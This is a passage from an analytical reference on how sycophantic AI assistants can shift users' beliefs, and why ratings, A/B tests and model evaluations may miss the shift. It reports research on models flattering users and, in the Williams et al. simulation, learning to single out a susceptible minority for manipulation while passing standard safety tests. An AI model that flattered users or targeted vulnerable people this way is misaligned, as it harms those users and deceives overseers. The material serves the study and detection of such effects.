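Sharma and colleagues speak of "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what happened to the user. They found signs that someone had adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. They consider this a lower bound, since a person who acts on bad advice may never come back to mention it. They also analysed each conversation separately, so they could not track a belief that grew over several weeks of chats.

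Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell well below average when there were signs that the user had actually acted against their own judgement or values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. But it stayed above average when there were signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief.

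The difference probably arises because users who regret a message know something went wrong and can complain, while users who have adopted a false belief think the conversation went well. This pattern is the most direct evidence from ordinary use that approval can stay high while beliefs become less accurate, but it is only a correlation. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, and people who seek validation may also rate generously.

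Whether such ratings affect a model depends on how the operator trains it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which is used in training to score replies by what people are likely to prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and checked which answers the preference model favoured. Choosing its favourites did not change the share of disempowering replies much, so the preference model was less dangerous than raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it did not correct the problem either.

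Some changes in users look like commercial success. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week trial in which people became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the sycophantic chatbot as from close friends and family. An operator would see this as growing use. The trial's questionnaires picked up the accompanying drop in satisfaction with real social contact only because they covered life outside the chat.

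### Who is missing from the averages

Average ratings can rise because critics leave, as with the assistant whose left-leaning users quit. Suppose the model in the rating example is at 0.8, 60 users agree with it exactly, and 40 still hold a belief of 0.1. The 60 rate it 1.0 and the 40 rate it 0.3, for an average of 0.72. If half of the 40 leave, the average rises to about 0.83, and if all of them leave, it rises to 1.0. The operator can see the departures in its retention figures, but people leave for many reasons, and new users who already share the model's view may replace them.

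A small affected group can also be hard to detect in average ratings, even if its members keep using the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues use the example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, of which 76,000 would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. If every one of those 76,000 went from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, the overall share of thumbs-up would fall by less than 0.08 percentage points.

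Training on user feedback could in theory create such a group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, these users discussed personal problems with a chatbot acting as a therapist. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful wishes. Even when this minority was only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with everyone else.

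A reviewer who read 50 of these conversations at random would have had a 36 per cent chance of seeing none from the minority. The ratings would not have helped, because the minority was pleased. If 80 per cent of all ratings were positive at the start, and the share of positive ratings from the minority then rose from 80 to 95 per cent, the overall figure would rise from 80 to 80.3 per cent, which looks like a slight improvement.

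Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change as well. The harmful models frequently scored no worse than the original, and some scored better. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into the process, which improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using other language models to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

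The simulated minority was probably easier to recognise than real people would be, because the researchers had another language model write background details that implied gullibility. The simulated feedback was also cruder than most real feedback. Still, the experiment showed that training can unintentionally produce a harm that doesn't show up in averages. About five months after the paper appeared, OpenAI released its April 2025 update, trained partly on users' ratings. The updated model flattered users in general, which is much easier to notice than targeting a few. Neither OpenAI's account of that update nor the Anthropic study reports a deployed model that learned to target susceptible users, though finding one was not the aim of either.

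### A model can fit data that it has caused

Operators usually compare a new version with the one it replaces, so the baseline moves with the system. In the rating example, suppose retraining moves the model from 0 to 0.8 in 16 releases of 0.05 each, and users close half the gap between their belief and the model's position before each new release. The rating starts at 0.9, never drops below that, and approaches 1.0 once the releases stop and users catch up. If the model had moved to 0.8 in a single release, the rating would have dropped immediately from 0.9 to 0.3.

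When the process ends, even a careful check of the model against fresh data may reveal nothing. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, explain why. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people produce while that model is in use. A model with settings θ* is performatively stable if:

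θ* = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

Here Z is a piece of data, ℓ is the size of the model's error on it, and E is the average. In words, no other settings would fit the data better, but the model itself brought those data about. An operator who retrains the model on them gets the same model back.

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The same mathematics can describe an assistant that predicts whether a type of user will agree with a claim. The model predicts agreement with probability ½ + θ, and the true probability is ½ + μ + εθ, where μ is the users' own leaning and ε is the strength of the model's influence on them. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. Without the assistant, 70 per cent of these users would agree.

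A model trained on data from before its release predicts that 70 per cent of users will agree. Once it is in use, 75 per cent do. This five-point error is a sign that something has changed, but operators normally respond by retraining. The next model predicts 75 per cent, and 76.25 per cent agree. Each further error is a quarter of the one before, and retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.267, where the model correctly predicts that 76.7 per cent of users will agree. The warning sign has then disappeared, although 6.7 points of the agreement exist only because of the model.

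An operator that understood this influence and aimed only for accurate predictions would shift these users by 10 points, instead of the stable model's 6.7. The settings with the lowest error, once the model's own effect on users is counted, are θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.4. With these settings, the model predicts 90 per cent agreement, but actual agreement is 80 per cent. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's, at 0.170 against 0.179, because people with a strong leaning are easier to predict than people who are nearly undecided.

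Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining converges on a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. The condition is ε < γ/β, or equivalently a loop gain, εβ/γ, below 1. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond, and γ and β describe the curvature and smoothness of the error function. When the data respond more strongly, retraining may never converge. In one of their examples, the retrained model alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

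Under some conditions, stable models have been shown to be close to the best achievable ones. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) cautions that this need not hold when the size of the model's influence is not known in advance. "Best" here means having the lowest prediction error, so a model can be close to the best while its users hold false beliefs. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) describes a performatively stable model as one that "appears optimal on the distribution it gives rise to".

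To discover the 6.7 points, the operator would need to know what users would have believed without the assistant, which is 70 per cent. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework by Perdomo and colleagues leaves out the case where nobody deploys the model, so it can't define the effect of deployment. An operator's records usually have the same gap, because they begin when people start to use the system. A survey from before the launch would help for a while, but beliefs also change with the news, so after a year nobody could tell how much of the change came from the assistant.

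Old records may also be incomplete. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to look back over a year. In that sample, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025 but remaining below 10 per cent. A growing share of conversations about sensitive subjects can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

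Several other explanations fit the data. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude. People may also have complained less as models made fewer obvious mistakes, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the remaining feedback. The rise roughly coincided with Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, so the new models can't be the whole cause. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. If so, testing the models alone would have shown progress while the rated conversations were getting worse.

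### Why product tests miss slow loops

Operators do have a way to find out what would have happened otherwise. In an A/B test, they randomly give some users a new version of the system and leave others on the old one, then compare the two groups. Such tests work well for effects that appear quickly. If a shift in belief approaches its full size gradually, the share that has appeared after time *t* is:

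1 − e^(−t/τ)

The time constant τ is how long it takes for 63 per cent of the shift to appear. If τ is one year, a two-week test captures 1 − e^(−14/365), or 3.8 per cent, of the shift.

Suppose the full shift is 10 points on a 100-point scale and users' beliefs have a standard deviation of 30 points. After two weeks, the groups differ by 0.38 points. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference *d* at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about 15.7 × 30²/d² users.

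| Length of test | Difference between the groups | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.38 points | 100,000 |
| 1 month | 0.79 points | 23,000 |
| 3 months | 2.2 points | 2,900 |
| 1 year | 6.3 points | 350 |

A large operator can easily find 100,000 users for each group, since ChatGPT alone has more than 800 million users a week, according to Sharma and colleagues. Even if only 2 per cent of users shifted, by 30 points each, a test that ran until the full effect appeared would need about 39,000 people per group.

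Large operators lack a measure of users' beliefs. OpenAI says its A/B tests collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. With 100,000 people per group, such a test can detect a very small change in ratings. But if the new version flatters people, its ratings may well rise, and a bigger test would only make the operator more confident that the new version was better.

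They also lack a control group that shared retraining does not affect. When an operator trains one model on all users' conversations and deploys it to all of them, both groups change at once. Suppose 4 of the 10 points come from a user's own conversations and the other 6 from what the shared model has learned from all its users. However long the test runs, the groups won't differ by more than 4 points, because the other 6 affect both equally.

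If 1 per cent of users try a new version, they supply about 1 per cent of the feedback for the next round of training. The test therefore measures how people respond to this version, but not what the next version would learn if everyone had used this one. If the results are good, the operator releases the new version to all users, and there is no longer a control group.

### What made the April 2025 update visible?

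OpenAI did notice the flattering update to GPT-4o quickly. It began the release on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. After two days of monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback, it concluded on Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

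Before the release, nearly every formal check had looked good. The offline evaluations, which test a model with prepared questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, were generally positive. The small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users and dangerous subjects, and none of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. The company was researching emotional reliance and the tendency to mirror users, but had not yet made that work part of its release process.

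The best warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, some of whom said that the model "felt" slightly off. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI had told its testers to concentrate on tone and style and had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and its measurements, and released the model because users in the test had responded well. Willison (2025) called this the biggest mistake in the episode. The newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic, noting that it can be very hard to say exactly what is wrong with an odd model and that relying on such impressions feels risky when hundreds of other signals look fine.

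In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But users complained within a few days. OpenAI doesn't explain why they reacted differently from the people in the A/B test. Perhaps flattery is pleasant at first but becomes irritating after dozens of replies. The full release may also have mattered because it let users show each other the most absurd examples, which people in a small test can't do.

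This change was unusually easy to see because it reached all users within two days, while they could still remember how ChatGPT had written the week before. It also affected the style of replies, which anyone can judge without knowing the right answer, and it was exaggerated enough to be funny. In the rating example, it corresponds to the single large move that cuts the score to 0.3, although the A/B test shows that even a sudden change does not always lower ratings straight away.

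GPT-4o's flattery could already shift people's judgement when it attracted much less attention, and the public backlash came only when a later version became noticeably worse. In the preprint of their study, Cheng and colleagues specify that they used GPT-4o as it was in November 2024, months before the update. They chose four conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had sided with that person. They then showed its replies, with small changes to the wording of the verdict, to people who imagined themselves in the same situation. These people rated themselves about 2 points more in the right on a 7-point scale than people who read a critical reply.

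OpenAI detected a change in its model's behaviour, but its account gives no sign that it tried to measure changes in users' beliefs, either during those few days or afterwards. If users had come to hold false beliefs over the previous year, the episode would not have revealed them.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let testers' impressions block a release even when its metrics are good. Both changes make another sudden increase in sycophancy less likely to reach users. Testers' impressions are less useful for catching a slow increase, because testers use the product too. A tester who has spent a year with a model that became slightly more flattering each month may find the latest version normal.

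## What measurements could reveal the shift in time?

An operator can detect a shift in its users' beliefs only by measuring those beliefs directly and comparing them with something the AI system has not changed. Usage figures can't reveal such a shift. In a model from *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), people keep using a strongly sycophantic system almost all the time, even when its picture of their values is out of date.

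### Repeated surveys outside the product

A survey company could ask the same people about the same subjects every few months. This would measure beliefs rather than approval, and it would include people who have stopped using the system and no longer appear in the operator's data. Following the same people also keeps the sample small. Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale, and users and non-users have moved 2 points apart. With new samples each time, a survey needs about 3,500 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If each person's answers in two rounds have a correlation of 0.8, a comparison of how much people changed needs only about 1,400. (The worked examples in this section are this reference's own.)

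The choice of questions matters, because problems may be concentrated in a few subjects. *Safety Nudges* (2026) flagged 68.8 per cent of turns in conversations about physical health as risky, although these conversations made up less than 6 per cent of its sample. Questions about trust also need care. Two sets of ratings in that study differed significantly in how correct people thought chatbots were (4.07 and 3.87 out of 5), but not in how much people trusted them (3.27 and 3.20).

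Asking people whether their beliefs have drifted would not help much because, as Lopez-Lopez and colleagues point out, people often don't notice the drift. It is more useful to ask them about the claims themselves and how sure they are of them. Even then, a survey can't show what caused a change, because people choose whether and how much to use a chatbot.

### When reported beliefs do not move

Surveys record what people report, which may differ from what they believe. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each of 7,200 trials, participants learned whether the AI's answer had been right, then rated from 0 to 100 how far they expected it to be right in future. In 67.3 per cent of trials the rating did not change, and in 76.4 per cent it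 changed by less than five points.

On average, the ratings moved about half as far as Bayes' rule implies (a slope of 0.494). In the trials where they moved at all, the slope was 0.949. The average therefore combines many ratings that did not change with a smaller number that moved about as far as Bayes' rule implies. The higher slope is partly due to selection, because it excludes every trial in which people did not respond, and Biswas and colleagues use it only as a description.

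People whose ratings never moved received feedback just as surprising as everyone else's and finished with a higher average error (0.295 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.211 for the others), so they hadn't simply started with the right answer. But their constant ratings don't prove that their beliefs stayed the same, because people may round their answers, get tired of the questions, or ignore a change that seems too small to report.

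Rounding can make slow drift look like a sudden shift. If a user's confidence in a claim rises by one point a month and she rounds her answers to the nearest ten, they may stay the same for most of a year and then jump by ten points. Across thousands of users, the jumps come at different times, so the average still rises smoothly. An operator could therefore trust the average more than any one user's record, but would still need individual records to tell gradual drift from a jump between two stable regimes.

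Surveying people can also change their answers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often form preferences while answering questions about them, so the wording and order of the questions affect the result. One check is to compare people who answer every round of a survey with others who answer only once.

### Comparison groups that retraining does not reach

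An operator could keep a random group of users on a frozen model for a year or more while everyone else receives updates. Ordinary product tests are too short and compare each version only with the one before. In the earlier example of a 10-point shift, both groups in a product test received the 6 points that came from shared retraining. A frozen group would not, so a gap of up to 6 points would appear between it and the other users. The remaining 4 points came from users' own conversations, which the frozen group also has, so measuring them would require another group that did not use the assistant at all.

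A frozen group is expensive because the operator has to run and secure an old model. Its users also miss improvements, and some will leave, so the survey has to follow everyone originally assigned to the group. The method also underestimates the shift if people in the group pick up beliefs from friends who use the updated model.

To study retraining itself, researchers would have to randomise whole communities, such as towns or universities, and give each one a copy of the model that learns only from its own members. Some copies would learn from user feedback, and the others would not. The cost is high because members of a community tend to resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. If *m* people in each community answer the survey and the correlation between members is ρ, the number of people needed rises by a factor of:

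1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 1,000 people per community, even a correlation of 0.02 between members of the same community multiplies the required sample size by 21. Detecting a 2-point difference with new samples would then take about 74 communities on each side of the comparison. With 100 people per community, it would take about 105, so adding communities helps far more than adding people to each one.

Training just one model for each side of the trial could mislead, though it would be cheaper, because one retrained model can't show whether its outcome was typical. In the shopping experiment described earlier, five runs under the same conditions ended in very different states.

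Trials in small communities may also miss a tipping point, because the loop gain in the equations by Qiu and colleagues rises with the number of users. If trust is 0.01 on each side, the gain is 0.1 with 1,000 users and 100 with a million. A system could therefore look safe in a small trial even though it would lock in a false belief across a whole country. This problem disappears if the model averages its users' views instead of adding up their confidence.

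### Testing the system instead of its users

Asking every version of a model the same questions requires far fewer resources and shows how far the model has moved from a fixed starting point. In the earlier example with 16 small releases, each version differed from the last by only 0.05, but the final version differed from the first by 0.8. The operator should keep some questions secret, since a model may learn published ones during training. It should also ask the questions both with and without a user's history, because memory profiles made several models more agreeable.

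Tests of the model alone, including the sycophancy tests OpenAI has promised, can't detect a change in users. A model that gives the same answers for three years may still strengthen users' false beliefs throughout that time.

Ghosh and colleagues suggested starting many conversations from a neutral position. The final beliefs should gather around one value if the loop has one stable regime, but may form two clusters if it has two. In their symmetric example, half the users would end up giving the delusion a probability of about 83 per cent and half about 17 per cent, so the average would remain at 50 per cent and hide the split.

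This test is easy to run with simulated users. If one conversation in 20 ends in the less common regime, running 59 gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. But the result depends on how realistically the simulated users react. Conversations that start with a neutral user can also miss a regime that only people with firm opinions reach, as in the variant where the chatbot hardly echoes a mild opinion. Some conversations should therefore begin with a user who is already fairly convinced.

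### Estimating the loop gain

By varying how agreeable a chatbot is, researchers could estimate how close its users are to a tipping point without taking anyone past it. In the equation by Ghosh and colleagues, a slight leaning grows at the rate *a* − 2*r*, or fades if this is negative. Here *a* is the strength of the chatbot's echo, *e*, multiplied by the user's response to flattery, *s*. The rate is therefore:

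rate = se − 2r

This is a straight line in *e*, so two measurements determine it. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to a chatbot with an echo of 0.1 or 0.3 and find that slight leanings fade at rates of 0.40 and 0.20 a week. The slope gives s = 1, and the intercept gives 2r = 0.5. Leanings would stop fading at an echo of 0.5, which is the tipping point. A chatbot with an echo of 0.28, the highest that Botas and colleagues measured in ordinary conversation, would have a loop gain of 0.28/0.5 = 0.56.

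If each rate could be wrong by even 0.05 in either direction, the tipping point could lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8. The estimate also describes the average user, and a minority who respond much more strongly to flattery could already be past their own tipping point. A trial lasting a few weeks would include the effects of conversation but not those of later retraining.

Existing experiments come close to this design. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* compared random examples with examples chosen to fit a participant's guess, and a test of loop gain could use several mixtures of the two. The paper argues that a conversation with a sycophantic chatbot feels productive because the examples fit what the user asked for, so researchers should not rely on participants' own impressions. The trial would also have to expose some people to more flattery than others. Making the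 current product less agreeable for some users would be more ethical than making it more agreeable for anyone.

### Warning signs before a tipping point

As a system approaches a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. If the system's recovery rate is *k*, a disturbance shrinks to exp(−*kt*) of its original size after time *t*. At the tipping point, *k* reaches zero and disturbances no longer fade.

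Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, brought together the theory and early evidence from fields as different as climate science and medicine. They explain that the recovery rate can be measured directly by disturbing the system slightly, or indirectly from its natural fluctuations. Random events constantly push a belief up and down. In a short time d*t* they add σ²d*t* to its variance, where σ is the strength of the noise, while recovery removes 2*k* times the current variance times d*t*. The two balance when:

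variance = σ²/(2k)

If deviations decay at rate *k*, a fraction exp(−*k*) of any deviation remains after one unit of time, so readings taken one unit apart have a correlation of exp(−*k*). As *k* falls toward zero, this correlation rises toward 1 and the variance grows in proportion to 1/*k*.

In the single-user equation, *k* is 2*r* − *a* for a user near doubt. With *r* = 0.5, *k* falls from 1.0 to 0.1 as the loop gain *a* rises from 0 to 0.9.

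| Loop gain | Recovery rate, *k* | Variance compared with the start | Correlation between successive readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 |

If disturbances arrive continuously, the variance grows tenfold even though the average belief stays at 50 per cent. Scheffer and colleagues also give a version with one disturbance before each reading, in which the variance grows only 4.8-fold. The correlations are the same in both versions.

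Near a tipping point, readings may also become lopsided because the system spends more time on the side nearer the other regime. Or they may jump back and forth between the two regimes, which Scheffer and colleagues call flickering. They cite a study that found rising correlation before all eight of the abrupt climate changes it examined.

The correlation between successive rounds may give only a late warning of the shift. In the law office, where clerks stop checking AI answers as the advantage of checking falls, this correlation equals the loop gain. It is 0.12 when the advantage is 0.40 and only 0.39 when the advantage has fallen to 0.30, about 70 per cent of the way to the tipping point. It reaches 0.87 when the advantage is 0.26, just before nearly everyone stops checking.

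### False alarms and missed shifts

Rising variance has many causes. An election campaign, for example, could make political opinions fluctuate more even if they were far from a tipping point. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the warning signs but never tip. *Virality detection and control strategies in rumor models* (2025) finds that, in a mathematical model of rumours, correlation rises near the threshold but can be misleading on its own. Variance may even fall before a shift, so *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) recommends checking that variance and correlation show similar trends.

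Sudden shocks give no warning. A bereavement might push someone whose beliefs were stable the day before into a delusional belief, and an update might make a chatbot far more agreeable overnight. The warning signs apply when conditions slowly weaken a stable regime. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* distinguishes at least three other kinds of tipping, which relate to the signs in different ways.

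Conditions can also change too fast for the signs to develop. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, point out that the method works only if conditions change much more slowly than the system recovers. If *k* is 0.1 a week, a disturbance takes ten weeks to lose 63 per cent of its size. OpenAI released five major updates of GPT-4o in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks, so each new version might arrive before anyone could measure the recovery rate under the old one.

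Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also show that unrelated fluctuations in the recorded quantity can hide the signs until the tipping point is very near. Survey error could do the same. If beliefs have a variance of 1 at the start and survey error adds 20, a tenfold rise in the variance of beliefs raises the total variance by only 43 per cent, from 21 to 30. Independent errors would also reduce the measured correlation from 0.37 to 0.02 at the start and from 0.90 to 0.30 at the end.

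A monthly survey gives only 12 readings a year, and a correlation estimated from so few is typically wrong by about 0.25. Pooling thousands of people would help, but people who permanently disagree with each other each give similar answers from month to month, which looks like slow recovery unless researchers first subtract each person's average.

Results from ecology, where researchers have tested these signs most, are discouraging. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) found that common indicators could have high error rates even under favourable assumptions. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested indicators on long plankton records from nine lakes, and most did no better than chance. Only 4 of the 18 plankton communities had changed in the way the theory requires,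 and O'Brien and colleagues conclude that ecologists should look for signs of weakening that do not depend on this theory.

### Has anyone tried this on conversations with AI?

No published study appears to have used these statistics to detect a coming shift in the beliefs of people who use AI systems. *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) proposes rising variance in disagreement as a warning when nobody can measure how strongly the parts of a system influence each other, but it bases this on a mathematical model. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) uses a different method to forecast, turn by turn, when a language model's output will change for the worse, and does not cover the user's beliefs.

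The closest test concerns arguments between people. In *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*, Litchiowong (2026) studied 652 discussions among Wikipedia editors, 389 of which ended in a personal attack. In the paper's theory, attempts to repair a misunderstanding can suddenly collapse, and the equation has the same form as the one for the law office. The variance of several measures, including how much the speakers' vocabularies differed, followed a different trend before an attack than in civil discussions. The differences were small, at 0.20 to 0.36 standard deviations.

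On the three measures with significant differences, variance fell during the last five turns in both groups, and fell faster in the discussions that ended in an attack, whereas the theory predicts a rise. Litchiowong suggests that variance had already peaked and was collapsing as the discussion settled into its new state, but an operator waiting for it to rise would have missed the shift. The correlation in the vocabulary measure did rise, as the theory predicts. In 1,169 discussions from a Reddit forum, only one of the four reported indicators differed significantly. Conversations with chatbots can be much longer, so they may provide better data, but they show beliefs only when users express them.

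### Calibration debt

Operators could also track whether people rely on an AI system more than independent evidence justifies. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call a growing gap between actual and justified reliance "calibration debt". They argue that reliance increases when everyday use goes well, and serious failures are too rare to reduce it again, so the gap may first become visible in a case with serious consequences. They illustrate this with a schematic graph but do not measure the gap.

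Measuring reliance alone is not enough. If a user keeps deferring to a chatbot that has become less accurate than she is, her reliance is no longer justified, but it looks the same in the usage data.

To detect the shift, the operator would have to check a random sample of answers against independent evidence after every release. It would also have to test how well people do without the system. It should run both checks separately for each subject, since an assistant may be excellent at grammar and poor at law. These checks are of little use for moral or personal questions with no agreed answer. Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend that people using AI for important decisions write a justification in their own words, which would give reviewers some evidence of whether those people had thought about the answer.

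### A budget for influence

Measurements become more useful if someone decides in advance how much change is too much. Kanwal and Tran propose a budget for how far a system may shift people's preferences. Let Δₜ be the distance at time *t* between users' expected preferences with the system and their expected preferences under a baseline. The system must satisfy two conditions:

Σ Δₜ ≤ B and Δₜ ≤ δ at every time t

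Here *B* is the total budget and δ is the largest distance allowed at any one time. If the distance is 1, 2, 3 and 4 points over four weeks, the system has used 10 points of its budget. A lasting shift keeps using the budget after preferences stop moving, so a small permanent effect can use as much of the budget as a large temporary one.

Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline. With δ = 4, preferences could move 4 points in a single week. Using expected preferences causes a more serious problem when there are two stable regimes. If a neutral user is equally likely to end at 17 or 83 per cent, her expected position stays at 50, and the system uses none of the distance it is allowed. Comparing the whole range of outcomes instead of the average would correct this.

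Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings, and a human tutor when the system is used for teaching. If the baseline is the previous version of the model, a long series of small shifts can pass unnoticed. The operator could instead compare against life without AI, but may no longer be able to observe it once nearly everyone uses such systems. Staying close to that baseline can also be bad for the user. A chatbot that talks someone out of an addiction moves them far from where they would otherwise have been, which a strict budget would count as excessive influence. Kanwal and Tran accept that protecting people's agency may require intervention in such cases.

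Kanwal and Tran propose a separate rule for facts, under which a system should not be expected to increase the error in beliefs that affect people's preferences. This rule addresses false beliefs more directly and would let a chatbot correct a mistake. But someone has to decide what counts as an error, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where reliable evidence is limited.

### Privacy and the misuse of belief data

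A survey that followed people's views on vaccines, politics and their own families for years would be valuable to advertisers, political campaigns and governments, and could help the operator influence its users. An experiment on flattery can estimate how strongly each type of user responds, and the operator could use those estimates to identify whose beliefs are easiest to change. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, training on ratings was enough for a model to learn to single out susceptible users.

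Training a model on the survey answers would be particularly risky, even if the operator only wanted to keep beliefs accurate. Training would reward whatever changed people's answers, whether or not it gave them good reasons. An independent body could reduce this risk by keeping the individual answers and giving the operator only group averages. That body would still decide which beliefs to monitor, and a government might be tempted to make that decision itself.

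Statistical methods can protect individuals further. In a randomised response survey, each person privately flips a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and otherwise gives a random yes or no. Nobody can tell whether a particular answer is truthful, but researchers can still estimate how many people hold a belief. The method needs more participants than a direct survey of the same precision, especially for rare beliefs: about four times as many if half of people hold the belief, and about 17 times as many if 5 per cent do.

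An operator could run fixed questions and simulated conversations on every release, because they need no personal data. It would still need volunteers to find out whether people's beliefs have changed. Under the earlier assumptions, a panel of 1,400 people per group could detect an average shift of 2 points. If only 2 per cent of users shifted, by 30 points each, the panel would need about 16,000 people per group.

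## Could such a state last for generations?

A state that is stable in a mathematical model may not last 30 years in reality, because the model holds everything else constant. Companies replace their AI models, users die and others grow up, and wars, discoveries and laws change what people believe. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, a population that passes the trust threshold keeps its error forever, but the model assumes that nobody dies and the chatbot is never replaced.

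A shared error or outdated value would probably need three conditions to last for decades. The loop would have to change something that recovers slowly, such as a profession's expertise or the stock of published text. People would need to have few independent sources, and new AI systems would have to inherit data from old ones.

Some arithmetic shows how much the last two matter. Suppose each of five rival systems has a 30 per cent chance of repeating some error. If the chances are independent, all five will repeat it only 0.24 per cent of the time, but if the systems all learned from the same text, all five could repeat it 30 per cent of the time. Suppose also that a company replaces its model every year. If each new model keeps 90 per cent of the previous one's error, 4 per cent of the error is left after 30 years; if each keeps 99 per cent, 74 per cent is left. A loop with two stable regimes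 could preserve an error even with poor copying, because users and system would restore what each release lost, as long as no release took them past the dividing line between the regimes.

### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models general knowledge as a slowly changing stock of this kind. In the model, people in each generation make decisions that require both general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of their own case, such as a patient's symptoms. Learning about one's own case also adds a little to the shared stock of general knowledge, but nobody is rewarded for that contribution. When an AI system gives good advice about individual cases, people therefore put less effort into learning, and the shared stock shrinks.

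The stock *X* is a precision, as in the lake example, and it changes from one generation to the next by:

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + Keₜ) + S

Here *e* is the effort each person makes, *K* is how well the community pools what people learn, and *S* is how much old knowledge goes out of date because the world changes. People choose *e* by weighing the work involved against the better decisions it brings. The reward for effort rises with *X*, since knowing a patient's symptoms doesn't help a doctor much if the doctor doesn't understand the disease. The reward falls as the AI's advice improves.

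The number of long-run states depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is the percentage change in effort when the reward for it changes by 1 per cent. When the stock of knowledge, *X*, is very small, maintaining it takes effort proportional to X². The reward for effort is then proportional to √X, so actual effort is proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, actual effort falls faster than the required effort as X falls, so a small stock shrinks to zero. Zero knowledge is then a stable state, and a high-knowledge state can exist alongside it. If ε is below 4, every positive starting stock leads to the same long-run level. Better AI advice still lowers that level, but the stock recovers if the advice is withdrawn.

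The table shows an example calculated for this reference, with ε = 5, S = 0.1 and K = 20. An AI accuracy of 1 means the system gives users as much information about their own case as they already have without effort. A decision succeeds only if the general judgement and the judgement about the individual case are both right.

| AI accuracy | Stock below which knowledge collapses | Stock in the high state | Successful decisions | Value after the cost of effort |
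|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00004 | 3.9 | 76% | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 2.8 | 74% | 0.71 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 53% | 0.53 |
| Above 1.02 | No high state | None | 0% in the end | 0 in the end |

Moderately accurate advice leaves people slightly better off, because the effort they save is worth more than the successful decisions they lose. Further increases in accuracy reduce their welfare, and the high state disappears when accuracy rises just above 1.02. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, welfare eventually falls as accuracy rises.

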